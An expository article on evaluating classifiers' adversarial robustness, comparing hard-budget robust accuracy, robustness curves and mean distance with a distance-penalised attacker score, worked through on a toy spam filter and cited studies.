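# Distance-penalised scores for adversarial robustness

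## Classifiers, evasions and the usual measures of robustness

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning classifier to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to fool it. The problem is older than deep learning. By 2004 spammers were adding innocent words to their messages to get past filters, and a decade later researchers showed that imperceptible changes to an image could change the label a neural network gave it. The alteration can also be physical. The security company McAfee stuck a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed-limit sign, which fooled a Tesla's camera system and made the car drive 50 mph over the limit.

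Almost any classifier will fail if an attacker is allowed to change the input enough, so a measure of robustness has to account for the size of the change. A distance-penalised score gives the attacker credit for the attack's success, minus a penalty for the distance the input moved. The usual measures mostly set a limit on the distance or average it instead.

### A classifier and its boundary

A classifier is a function that takes an input, written as a list of numbers, and returns a label. For a photograph the numbers are the brightness values of the pixels. A toy spam filter can make do with two: x₁ for the amount of sales talk in a message and x₂ for the density of links, each on some arbitrary scale. Suppose the filter computes

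3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10

and marks the message as spam when the result is positive. The points where the result is exactly zero form a straight line, and that line is the filter's decision boundary, the place where the label changes. Any linear classifier has a flat boundary like this one. The boundary of a neural network bends through a space of thousands of dimensions.

A spam message at (3, 2) scores 9 + 8 − 10 = 7, so the filter catches it. If the sender rewrites the message until it crosses the line, the filter lets it through. This is an evasion, a change of an input x into an x′ that a fixed, trained classifier gets wrong.

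How far the message had to move depends on the measure of distance. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes in all the coordinates, L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change in any one coordinate. The shortest route from (3, 2) to the boundary is different for each measure.

| Distance | Shortest move | Landing point | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | lower x₂ by 1.75 | (3, 0.25) | 1.75 |
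| L2 | lower x₁ by 0.84 and x₂ by 1.12 | (2.16, 0.88) | 1.4 |
| L∞ | lower both by 1 | (2, 1) | 1 |

Under L1, the sender does best to change only the links, which carry the larger weight. Under L∞, changing the second coordinate adds nothing to the distance as long as the change is no bigger than the change in the first, so the sender changes both equally. In images, L1 tends to favour large changes to a few pixels, and L∞ favours slight changes to every pixel.

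### The minimum adversarial distance

The minimum adversarial distance, ρ(x), is the smallest distance x must move before the classifier errs. It is zero if the classifier already errs on x.

For a linear classifier, which labels x by the sign of w·x + b, a short derivation gives ρ(x) exactly. Let δ be the move. To reach the boundary it must satisfy w·(x + δ) + b = 0, which means w·δ = −(w·x + b). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of w·δ is at most the length of w times the length of δ. So δ cannot be shorter than |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. A move straight along w, namely δ = −(w·x + b)w/‖w‖², has exactly that length and does reach the boundary. For a correctly classified input under L2, then,

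ρ(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

In the toy filter, w is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the distance is 7/5, the 1.4 in the table. At that distance the message sits on the line, not across it, but the usual convention counts this as a success. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives the matching formulas for the other two distances. For L1 the divisor is the largest weight, which gives 7/4, and for L∞ it is the sum of the absolute weights, which gives 7/7.

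Neural networks have no such formula. Researchers instead run an attack that searches for a small successful change. The length of the change it finds is an upper bound on ρ(x), since a better search might find a shorter one.

Authors also differ over what counts as an error. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) describes three definitions, which compare the classifier's label for the altered input with its label for the original input, the true label of the original input, or the true label of the altered input. The definitions agree when the classifier labels the original correctly and the alteration doesn't change the true label. The definition of ρ(x) above uses the true label of the original, on the assumption that rewritten spam is still spam.

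A classifier can have perfect accuracy and a tiny ρ(x) everywhere. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example with small square images, each containing a vertical or horizontal line. Each pixel has a small constant added if the line is vertical and subtracted if it is horizontal. A linear classifier that sums the pixels then labels every image correctly without using the line's direction. With 25 pixels and a constant of 0.01, an L2 perturbation of 0.05 is enough to reach the boundary, although the line's pixels differ from the background by 1.

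### Robust accuracy at a hard budget

An evaluation has to summarise ρ(x) over many inputs. Here are five spam messages with their distances under the toy filter.

| Message | Position | Filter's result | ρ(x) under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −3 | 0 |
| B | (2, 1.25) | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | (2, 2) | 4 | 0.8 |
| D | (3, 2) | 7 | 1.4 |
| E | (20, 10) | 90 | 18 |

Under the most common measure, the attacker may move each input by up to a fixed budget ε. The robust error R(ε) is the share of inputs that fail under such moves, so R(ε) = P(ρ ≤ ε). Robust accuracy is 1 − R(ε). With a budget of 1, messages A, B and C get through, so the robust error is 0.6 and the robust accuracy is 0.4.

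RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, works this way. Its largest track uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each one by up to 8. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 models on that track. The most robust had 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. In the notation above, R(0) is 6.4% and R(8/255) is at least 24.72%, since the attacks may have missed some evasions.

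The problem with a hard budget is that it allows a move of 0.99ε without penalty and rules out a move of 1.01ε entirely. Message D counts as robust under a budget of 1.39 but not under one of 1.41. A hard budget also ignores how far each message is from the limit. B and C are both within it and count as equal failures, although the sender of C has to move the message four times as far. D and E count as equal successes when both are beyond the limit, although E is nearly thirteen times as far from the boundary as D.

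The limit on perturbation size, ε, is often just a convention and doesn't mark a real change in what an attacker can do or a person can notice. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at a single value of ε, and Risse and colleagues knew of no stated reasons for the customary values. They also warned that a training method can achieve good robust accuracy by pushing the decision boundary just beyond ε from each input, while doing little else. On two image datasets, the robust error of the models they tested began to rise at a different rate at about the ε used in training, which they read as a possible sign of this.

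### The robustness curve

We can avoid choosing a single budget by plotting R(ε) against every budget ε, as Göpfert and colleagues proposed. They called the result a robustness curve. Many papers plot robust accuracy, 1 − R(ε), instead. For the five messages, the curve starts at 0.2, because the filter already misses A, and rises in steps to 0.4 at ε = 0.2, 0.6 at ε = 0.8, 0.8 at ε = 1.4 and 1 at ε = 18.

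This is the cumulative distribution of ρ, so it keeps all the information about the distances except which input each one belongs to. The curve depends on the norm. For a linear classifier, changing the norm multiplies every distance by the same factor, so the curve only stretches or shrinks. If the decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the curve's shape. When Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola, the L2 curve rose from zero to one in a single step, while the L1 and L∞ curves rose in several.

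Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that guidelines have long recommended reporting the whole curve, yet benchmarks still use one budget. This is presumably partly for convenience, since leaderboards rank classifiers by a single number. Two curves can also cross, and then the curves alone do not establish which classifier is more robust.

### The mean distance

The mean of ρ(x) over all inputs is a single number that needs no budget. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) lists it among the original definitions of adversarial robustness, and Fawzi and colleagues used a version of it in 2015. Their version counted any change of label, even if the original label was wrong. They distinguished it from the margin of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. That margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest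 training point, not the average distance.

The mean for the five messages is 20.4/5, or 4.08. This describes the filter poorly, because moves of 1.4 or less defeat it on four of the five messages. Those four have a mean of 0.6, and message E contributes 18 of the 20.4 total. A second filter with a ρ of 2 on every message would have a mean about half as large, yet no attack shorter than 2 would work on it.

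The robustness curve shows the cause. The mean equals the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1, which here divides into strips of 0.16, 0.36, 0.24 and 3.32. The last strip covers distances from 1.4 to 18, where only message E still has no successful evasion. The same arithmetic applies to some newer measures. The index that Scionis and colleagues use to rank defences divides the area under a model's robust-accuracy curve by a benchmark area common to all the models. They extend the area until every model has failed on every input, so they are ranking the defences by mean distance.

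In extreme cases the mean distance is useless as a measure of robustness. A filter that marks all mail as spam has an infinite ρ on every spam message, because no rewriting will get one through, and a ρ of zero on every legitimate message. On a test set split evenly between the two, its mean distance is infinite and its robust error is 0.5 at every budget. The problem is somewhat less severe for images, because pixel values are bounded.

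Even so, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, reported medians instead of means because of outliers. The outliers appeared especially with their simplest attack, which searches along a single direction, so some of them probably reflect a poor search rather than a distant boundary. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) explains that the median is the distance at which the error curve reaches 50%, so it again describes only one point on the curve. The median of the five messages is 0.8, and it would stay there if B moved out to 0.79 or D came in to 0.81.

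### How often and how far

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, tried to keep both kinds of information by reporting two numbers. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs with ρ at or below ε, which is the same as R(ε). Adversarial severity is the mean of ρ among only those inputs, so a single input with a very large ρ cannot distort it. A lower severity is worse because the failures lie closer to the original inputs. Bastani and colleagues considered frequency more important in most cases and used severity to separate networks with similar frequencies.

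With a budget of 1, the toy filter has a frequency of 0.6 and a severity of 0.33, the mean of 0, 0.2 and 0.8. If an improved filter raises message C from 0.8 to 1.2 and changes nothing else, the frequency falls to 0.4, which is better. But the severity goes from 0.33 to 0.1, which is worse, because C has dropped out of the average. The severity worsens even though no message has become easier to sneak through. It also still depends on the hard budget, which determines which failures enter the average.

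The open question is how one number can measure both whether an attack works and how far it had to move the input. A failure at 0.2 should count more than a failure at 0.8, and the result should not depend on message E or on a cut-off at exactly 1.

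## Success minus a price for distance

A failure at distance 0.2 will count for more than a failure at 0.8 if the attacker is penalised for distance. Suppose the attacker scores 1 for a successful evasion and 0 for an unsuccessful one, minus a penalty coefficient λ for each unit of distance. The attacker may change the input by any amount, and chooses the change that gives the highest score.

### The attacker's value at one input

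Let 1[error at x′] be 1 if the classifier errs at x′ and 0 if it doesn't, and let d(x, x′) be the distance from x to x′. The attacker's value at x is

v(x) = max over x′ of ( 1[error at x′] − λ·d(x, x′) ).

The maximum runs over every possible input, but it simplifies to a formula that depends on x only through the minimum adversarial distance:

v(x) = max(0, 1 − λρ(x)).

To derive this, take first an x that the classifier labels correctly, and sort the possible x′ into two groups.

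1. If the classifier is right at x′, the attacker gets 0 − λ·d(x, x′). This is negative unless x′ = x, so the best choice in this group is to leave the input alone and get 0.
2. If the classifier errs at x′, the attacker gets 1 − λ·d(x, x′). This is largest at the nearest error, which is at distance ρ(x), so the best choice in this group gives 1 − λρ(x).
3. The attacker takes the better of the two, which is max(0, 1 − λρ(x)).

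If the classifier already errs at x, the attacker gets 1 by doing nothing, and no choice can give more than 1. The formula also gives 1, because ρ(x) is zero. If no change of any size produces an error, ρ(x) is infinite and the value is 0.

Message D in the toy spam filter is at (3, 2). With λ = 0.5 and L2 distance, the shortest route to the boundary has length 1.4 and a penalty of 0.7, so the sender scores 0.3. Lowering both coordinates by 1 also reaches the boundary, but the distance is 1.414 and the score is 0.293. Stopping halfway along the shortest route incurs a penalty of 0.35 without reaching the boundary, so the score is −0.35.

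The identity also holds outside classification. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, derived it while studying how wrong a probability estimate, such as an insurer's chance of ruin, could be if the underlying model were slightly off. Their version uses an arbitrary closed set of outcomes in place of the set of errors. A closed set includes its own boundary, so in ordinary finite-dimensional space it has a nearest point. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, apply the same formula to classifiers and count a point exactly on the boundary as an error, as the toy filter does. Without that convention, the attacker would have to step slightly past the boundary, and their score could get arbitrarily close to 1 − λρ(x) without reaching it.

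For a linear classifier, v(x) is 1 everywhere on the wrong side of the boundary. On the right side, it falls linearly with distance from the boundary, reaching zero at 1/λ. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that this is the ramp loss, a known training objective, once the weights are rescaled to length λ. The more common hinge loss has the same slope but keeps rising on the wrong side, so a single badly misclassified point can dominate the total loss. In Ho-Nguyen and Wright's experiments, mislabelled data did less harm when they trained on the ramp loss.

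### The penalised score

The penalised score of a classifier is the average of these values over all inputs:

V(λ) = average of max(0, 1 − λρ(x)).

Lower is better for the classifier. Take three inputs at distances 0, 1 and 3, with λ = 0.5.

| ρ(x) | Cost of reaching an error | Attacker's best choice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | stay put | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | move to the nearest error | 0.5 |
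| 3 | 1.5 | stay put | 0 |

The score is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5, although the classifier ends up wrong on two thirds of the inputs. The score is lower because the distance penalty halves the value of the second evasion, which therefore adds only 0.5, while the error that was already there adds 1.

The five spam messages, at distances 0, 0.2, 0.8, 1.4 and 18, have values of 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 at the same λ, so the filter's score is 0.56. Message E, which made up most of the mean distance, adds nothing to the score and would add nothing at a distance of 1,800 either. A message's value also falls gradually with distance, rather than dropping suddenly as it does at a hard budget. Moving D from 1.39 to 1.41 would lower its value from 0.305 to 0.295.

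The improved filter that raised message C from 0.8 to 1.2 had a worse adversarial severity than the original, but its penalised score is better, at 0.52. In general, max(0, 1 − λρ) never rises as ρ grows, so a classifier can't get a worse score for moving its boundary further from an input. Its score may not improve either, because an input already more than 1/λ from an error has a value of zero.

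### Break-even distance and the units of λ

The break-even distance is 1/λ, where the penalty for moving the input equals the value of a guaranteed success. The attacker moves the input to the nearest error if that error is closer than 1/λ, and leaves the input alone if it is further away. At exactly 1/λ, both choices score zero, and Blanchet and Murthy allow either.

How the attacker breaks the tie changes the number of errors but not the score. With the three inputs above and λ = 1, the attacker is indifferent about the middle one, so the classifier may be wrong on one input or on two. The score is one third in both cases.

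Since λ multiplies a distance to give an amount of success, its unit is success per unit of distance. We therefore can't interpret a value of λ without knowing the norm and the scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, λ = 0.5 gives a break-even distance of 2. If the same pixels run from 0 to 255, every distance is 255 times as large, and λ has to be about 0.002 to describe the same attacker. Changing the norm also changes the score. Message D is 1.75 from the boundary under L1, 1.4 under L2 and 1 under L∞, so at λ = 0.5 its score is 0.125, 0.3 or 0.5.

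The break-even distance, 1/λ, is often easier to think about than λ because it has the same units as a hard budget. Setting it to 8/255, the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10, gives a λ of about 31.9.

In some settings, λ can naturally be read as a ratio of two amounts of money. If getting a message through earns a spammer 10 cents, and each unit of rewriting costs 5 cents, then λ is 0.5. Doubling both amounts doesn't change which messages are worth rewriting.

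Research on strategic classification uses this version to study people, such as applicants for loans or university places, who change their own data to get a favourable decision. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) models a person who gains u from a positive decision and pays a cost that depends on how far they move. They move only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than u. Dividing the gain and the cost by u gives the formula above, with acceptance in place of error. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) has a one-dimensional version, in which the institution accepts everyone whose score reaches a threshold. Only people who are below the threshold and within the break-even distance of it change their scores, and they raise them exactly to the threshold.

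However, applicants don't always want what an attacker wants. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's applicants want to be accepted whether or not they are qualified. If the classifier wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, the attacker in the penalised score already has an error and doesn't move, but the applicant has a reason to move and corrects the error by doing so. Their goals match for unqualified applicants and for spam.

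The appropriate distance penalty λ can also change in response to the classifier. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) uses university admissions as its example. Applicants can hire a tutor to learn test tricks, or cheat, without becoming any more likely to graduate. In the years after colleges made admissions tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and spending moved to essay coaching and extracurricular activities. After such a change, a score computed with the previous year's λ would be out of date for current applicants.

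### Very large and very small coefficients

Here is the toy filter's score on the five messages as λ falls.

| λ | Break-even distance | Messages the sender gains from | V(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | A | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | A, B, C | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | A, B, C, D | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 10 | A, B, C, D | 0.752 |
| 0.01 | 100 | all five | 0.959 |

As λ grows, the break-even distance 1/λ shrinks to zero and the score approaches R(0), the ordinary error rate, which counts only clean errors (inputs the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation). On a finite test set, the score equals R(0) once 1/λ is no larger than the smallest nonzero distance. For these messages, that happens at λ = 5.

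As λ goes to zero, the distance penalty vanishes, and every input that can be flipped at all counts fully. The score approaches the share of inputs with a finite ρ(x), which here is all five. This limit carries very little information about robustness, because an unrestricted attacker can replace one photograph with another, so almost any classifier that responds to its input will score close to 1.

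The filter that marks all mail as spam scores 0.5 on the evenly split test set at every positive λ, the same as its robust error. With a small enough λ, it would beat a highly accurate filter whose every decision could be reversed by a long enough rewrite. λ has to be large enough that we would still want a classifier to withstand break-even moves.

### An attacker with both a price and a hard budget

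A penalty can supplement a hard budget as well as replace one. In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) keep the usual hard budget, ε, and subtract λ times a penalty from the adversarial risk, the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong after the attack.

Their reason is that an attacker with only a hard budget loses nothing by moving inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, or inputs too far from the boundary for any allowed move to succeed. For a self-driving car, this would mean altering every image the camera might receive on any trip, which Pinot and colleagues consider highly unrealistic. The pointless moves leave the robust error unchanged, but they matter when a defender retrains on the altered data. They can also create a trivial stalemate between attacker and defender. Removing that stalemate was a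 step towards the paper's main theorem, which concerns whether the two sides can settle on fixed strategies.

Pinot and colleagues study two penalties. The norm penalty is the average L2 distance the attacker moves the inputs, which is the linear penalty used so far. They note that it is common in research on adversarial examples and that a well-known attack algorithm uses it. The mass penalty is the share of inputs the attacker moves, regardless of distance. They motivate it by a limit on how many queries the attacker can send to the classifier.

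They work out the attacker's best response to a fixed classifier in each case. Under both penalties, the attacker leaves an input alone if the classifier already gets it wrong or if it is more than ε from the boundary. The remaining inputs all get attacked, but they end up in different places:

- Under the norm penalty, the attacker moves each one to the nearest point on the boundary, since any further movement would cost extra.
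- Under the mass penalty, the attacker can move it to any point within ε where the classifier errs, because all of these cost the same.

With ε = 1 and λ = 0.5, both attackers would rewrite messages B and C and leave the other three alone. The norm-penalised attacker moves B by exactly 0.2, while the mass-penalised attacker could move it any distance from 0.2 to 1. In practice the difference may be small, because the exact nearest point on a complicated boundary is hard to compute. Pinot and colleagues expect that an attacker who settles for a point close to it will often behave the same way under either penalty.

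With both limits in place, the attacker's value under the norm penalty is max(0, 1 − λρ(x)) when ρ(x) is at most ε, and 0 otherwise because no allowed evasion exists. An attack must stay within the budget and its success must outweigh the penalty, so the attack radius is the smaller of ε and 1/λ.

For the five messages with ε = 1 and λ = 0.5, the break-even distance is 2, so the budget limits the attacker. Message D would be worth 0.3 without the budget but is now out of reach, so the score falls from 0.56 to 0.5. If λ is 2 instead, the break-even distance is 0.5 and the budget has no effect. The attacker could reach C but gives up on it because the penalty would be 1.6, and the score is 0.32.

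Pinot and colleagues consider only the first case. They assume that λ is below 1 and ε is at most 1, so 1/λ is larger than ε and every evasion within the budget is worth making. Their norm penalty therefore never prevents an evasion within the budget. It stops moves that gain the attacker nothing and reduces the value of each successful attack. Whether a λ below 1 is small enough also depends on the scale of the data. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, a budget of 0.8 becomes 204, and λ would have to be below 1/204 to keep the attack radius at ε.

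Combining a hard budget ε with the distance penalty brings back part of the sudden drop in the attacker's value. Whenever ε is smaller than 1/λ, the value drops from 1 − λε to zero at a distance of ε. In the example with λ = 0.5, it drops from 0.5 to zero at a distance of 1, half the drop under a hard budget alone.

The mass penalty gives even less information about distance. Clean errors are worth 1, and all other inputs within the budget are worth 1 − λ. For λ below 1, the score is therefore

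(1 − λ)·R(ε) + λ·R(0),

a weighted average of the robust error and the ordinary error. For the toy filter this is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. Messages B and C count equally again, as they do under a hard budget alone.

### Other shapes of penalty

The penalty for a move doesn't have to be proportional to its length. Let φ(r) be the penalty for moving a distance r, with φ(0) = 0 and φ never decreasing. The derivation still holds because no error has a smaller penalty than the nearest one, so the nearest error remains a best target. The attacker's value becomes max(0, 1 − φ(ρ(x))). The shape of φ determines which inputs are worth attacking and how much they count.

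The table compares four shapes at λ = 0.5, with no hard budget. Message A is worth 1 in every row.

| Penalty | Cost of moving r | Break-even distance | B (0.2) | C (0.8) | D (1.4) | E (18) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | λr | 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Quadratic | λr² | 1.41 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Logarithmic | λ ln(1 + r) | 6.39 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.64 |
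| Fixed charge | λ for any move | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

**A linear penalty** describes an attacker who loses the same amount for each unit of change, such as a spammer who pays someone by the word to rewrite messages. If each feature has its own constant penalty per unit of change, the attacker does best by changing only one feature. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves that people who respond to a linear classifier change only the feature that raises their score most per unit of penalty. Under L1, the toy filter's sender likewise changed only the links.

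**A quadratic penalty** cancels out the gain from a successful attack at a distance of the square root of 1/λ. It penalises small changes very little and large ones heavily, which suits an attacker who is worried about being noticed. Researchers also choose it for mathematical convenience. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) typically uses squared distance, and measures success by the classifier's loss, which varies continuously, instead of by 0 or 1. If the loss is smooth and the coefficient is large enough, loss minus penalty has a single peak, which an algorithm can find by climbing uphill. A 0-or-1 measure of success lacks this advantage because it jumps at the boundary.

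Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld suggest a logarithmic penalty as one alternative that may be more realistic. It penalises the first unit of change most and each later unit less, as might suit someone who has to learn a trick before using it. They observe that straight-line distance, sometimes squared, is by far the most common penalty in strategic classification. Their method requires only the largest distance a person would be willing to move, which is the same as the break-even distance, and not the whole shape of φ.

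**A fixed penalty** for each altered input models an attacker who has to work to gain access to the input, for example by intercepting a message, but can then change it freely. This attacker attacks every input that can be flipped, including message E, if λ is below 1, and none if λ is above 1. The penalty doesn't limit distance, so Pinot and colleagues' mass penalty also needs a hard budget.

Some penalties on attackers are meant to make the problem easier to solve, rather than to discourage larger distances. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) penalises a randomising attacker for departing from a uniform choice among the inputs within ε.

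Comparing shapes at the same λ can be misleading, because λ has different units in each row. The linear and quadratic penalties are equal at a distance of 1, but the unit of measurement determines which moves have that distance. If we halved the unit, the linear λ would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.25 to describe the same attacker, and the quadratic λ from 0.5 to 0.125. It is fairer to match the break-even distances. A quadratic penalty that breaks even at 2 has a λ of 0.25 and gives the toy filter a score of 0.668, compared with 0.56 for the linear penalty. When the break-even distances match, the quadratic score is never lower than the linear one, because the quadratic penalty is smaller for every move short of break-even.

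Raising the power p reduces the penalty for moves shorter than the break-even distance and increases it for longer ones. With a break-even distance of 2 and a penalty of (r/2)ᵖ, a move of length 1 is penalised by 0.5 when p is 1, 0.25 when p is 2 and about 0.001 when p is 10. As p goes to infinity, the penalty goes to zero inside the break-even distance and to infinity outside it, which is a hard budget. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same family of powers, but limits the average penalty over all inputs instead of subtracting it from the score. There too, setting p to infinity gives the standard limit of ε on each input.

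## Comparing classifiers with one coefficient or many

The penalised score V(λ) and the robustness curve R(ε) summarise the same distances, and the score is an area under the curve. We can use this to work out when two classifiers keep the same order at every λ and when their order depends on λ.

### The score as an area under the curve

Take one input at distance ρ and test it against every hard budget from zero to the break-even distance, 1/λ. The classifier withstands the budgets below ρ and fails at the others, which cover a length of 1/λ − ρ. If ρ is more than 1/λ, it withstands them all and the length is zero. Multiplying the length by λ gives max(0, 1 − λρ), the attacker's value at that input. The share of all inputs that fail at a budget ε is R(ε), so averaging over the inputs gives

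V(λ) = λ ∫ R(ε) dε, with the integral running from 0 to 1/λ.

The penalised score is therefore the average robust error over all budgets up to break-even. For the toy spam filter at λ = 0.5, break-even is at a budget of 2. The robust error is 0.2 up to a budget of 0.2, then 0.4 up to 0.8, 0.6 up to 1.4 and 0.8 up to 2. The areas under these four steps are 0.04, 0.24, 0.36 and 0.48, which add up to 1.12. Dividing by the budget of 2 gives an average of 0.56, the same score as before.

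We can also read the score as the expected robust error against an attacker whose hard budget is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1/λ. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* likewise treats robustness as performance averaged over a distribution of perturbation sizes, and suggests a uniform distribution when nothing better is known. Other penalties correspond to other distributions. If the penalty for a move of length r is φ(r), each budget ε gets a weight of φ′(ε), the penalty's slope at ε. A quadratic penalty therefore gives more weight to larger budgets, and a logarithmic one gives more to smaller budgets.

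Since R(ε) never falls as ε grows, the average can't be lower than R(0), the ordinary error rate. This dependence on R(0) is useful for ranking classifiers. If we subtracted R(0) from the score, a classifier that got every input wrong would have a perfect score of zero. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) objects to this kind of dependence, arguing that the area under a robust-accuracy curve can't fairly be compared across models with different clean accuracy. But that paper aims to rank attacks, and an attack shouldn't get credit for errors the classifier already made without it.

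### The Robustness Index

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, arrived at nearly the same number from the other direction. Their Robustness Index is the average accuracy under attack over all budgets up to a maximum, ε_max:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, with the integral running from 0 to ε_max.

If the attack is the best possible, Acc(ε) = 1 − R(ε), so RI = 1 − V(1/ε_max). Choosing the index's largest budget, ε_max, is therefore the same as choosing a break-even distance, even though the index contains no penalty or λ.

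Rajhans and Khawarey rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and set ε_max to 0.3 under L∞, which corresponds to a λ of about 3.33. They trained small neural networks to detect phishing websites and network intrusions, and measured accuracy at ten budgets. On the phishing data, training on attacked examples raised the index from 0.61 to 0.71 against FGSM, an attack that takes one full-length step, while clean accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.89.

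Another of their results can't be right. For the retrained intrusion detector, they report an index of 0.92 against PGD, an attack that takes many small steps, but the model's clean accuracy is only 0.73. An attacker can leave an input unchanged, so robust accuracy, and therefore its average, can't exceed clean accuracy. Either the attack turned wrong answers into right ones or the figures contain a mistake. In a longer follow-up, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), Rajhans and Khawarey report a smaller gain from retraining, of 0.08 to 0.12.

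The follow-up also covers random forests and XGBoost, two popular kinds of classifier built from many decision trees. The table gives their index, and the penalised score it implies, under Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs.

| Dataset | Random forest, RI | Random forest, V | XGBoost, RI | XGBoost, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URLs | 0.793 | 0.207 | 0.362 | 0.638 |
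| UNSW-NB15 (intrusions) | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.299 | 0.701 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (intrusions) | 0.482 | 0.518 | 0.460 | 0.540 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 0.492 | 0.508 | 0.438 | 0.562 |

The random forest is far more robust on the phishing data and somewhat less robust on UNSW-NB15. The gaps on the last two datasets are small given that the test used 300 examples. The clean accuracies are all above 96% and do not reflect these differences in robustness.

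Rajhans and Khawarey warn that two values of the index are comparable only if they share the same ε_max, which in our terms means the scores must use the same λ. The choice of attack also affects the index. Against XGBoost on the phishing data, the ZOO attack gave an index of 0.980 because it found almost no evasions, while Square Attack found many.

An average over budgets can reveal damage that a test at the largest budget would miss. When Rajhans and Khawarey retrained the random forest on phishing examples attacked at the full budget of 0.3, its index fell from 0.769 to 0.720. They attribute the fall to worse performance at moderate budgets.

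### Two classifiers that change places

Suppose every input to classifier A is at distance 1 from an error. For classifier B, half the inputs are at 0.2 and half are at 3.

| Measure | A | B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 2 | 0 | 0.5 | B |
| Mean distance | 1 | 1.6 | B |
| V at λ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | B |
| V at λ = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.42 | A |

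For any λ between 1/3 and 1, an attacker gains from attacking all of A's inputs and only the nearer half of B's. A's score is then 1 − λ, and B's is half of 1 − 0.2λ, or 0.5 − 0.1λ. The two scores are equal at λ = 5/9. B is more robust at any smaller coefficient, and A is more robust at larger ones until λ reaches 5, where both scores are zero.

At λ = 5/9, the break-even distance is 1.8, but the robustness curves cross at a budget of 1. The two differ because the score averages robust error over budgets. Between budgets of 0.2 and 1, B's robust error is higher by 0.5, which gives A a lead of 0.4 in area. Beyond 1, A's robust error is higher by 0.5, so A's lead disappears after another 0.8, at a budget of 1.8.

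So a penalty doesn't remove the need to decide which distances matter, although it makes the decision less abrupt than a hard budget does.

### When the order is the same for every coefficient

Let I(t) be the area under the robustness curve from 0 to t. Then V(λ) = λ·I(1/λ). Since λ is positive, one classifier has a lower score than another at λ exactly when it has a smaller area up to 1/λ. Since 1/λ takes every positive value as λ does, one classifier scores at least as well as another at every λ if and only if its I(t) is never above the other's.

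Economists call this second-order stochastic dominance and use it to compare investments. If one investment dominates another, everyone who wants more money and dislikes risk will prefer it or be indifferent between the two. Here, distance from an error takes the place of money. Any measure that increases with distance, but by less for each added unit, will rank the dominant classifier at least as high as the other.

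If one robustness curve is never above the other, the area under it can't be larger, so the order is the same at every λ. The order can also stay the same when the curves cross. For example, if the further half of B's inputs were moved in from 3 to 1.5, B would still have the lower robust error at budgets from 1 to 1.5, but A's lead in area would shrink only from 0.4 to 0.15, and A would not have the worse score at any λ.

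Two numbers are often enough to rule out dominance:

- At large λ, the scores approach the clean error rates, so a dominant classifier can't have a higher clean error.
- At small λ, once the break-even distance exceeds every ρ, the score is exactly 1 minus λ times the mean distance. A dominant classifier therefore can't have a smaller mean distance.

Classifiers A and B both have zero clean error, but B has errors closer to its inputs and also a larger mean distance. A must therefore score better at some large coefficients and B at small ones, so their ranking reverses somewhere in between.

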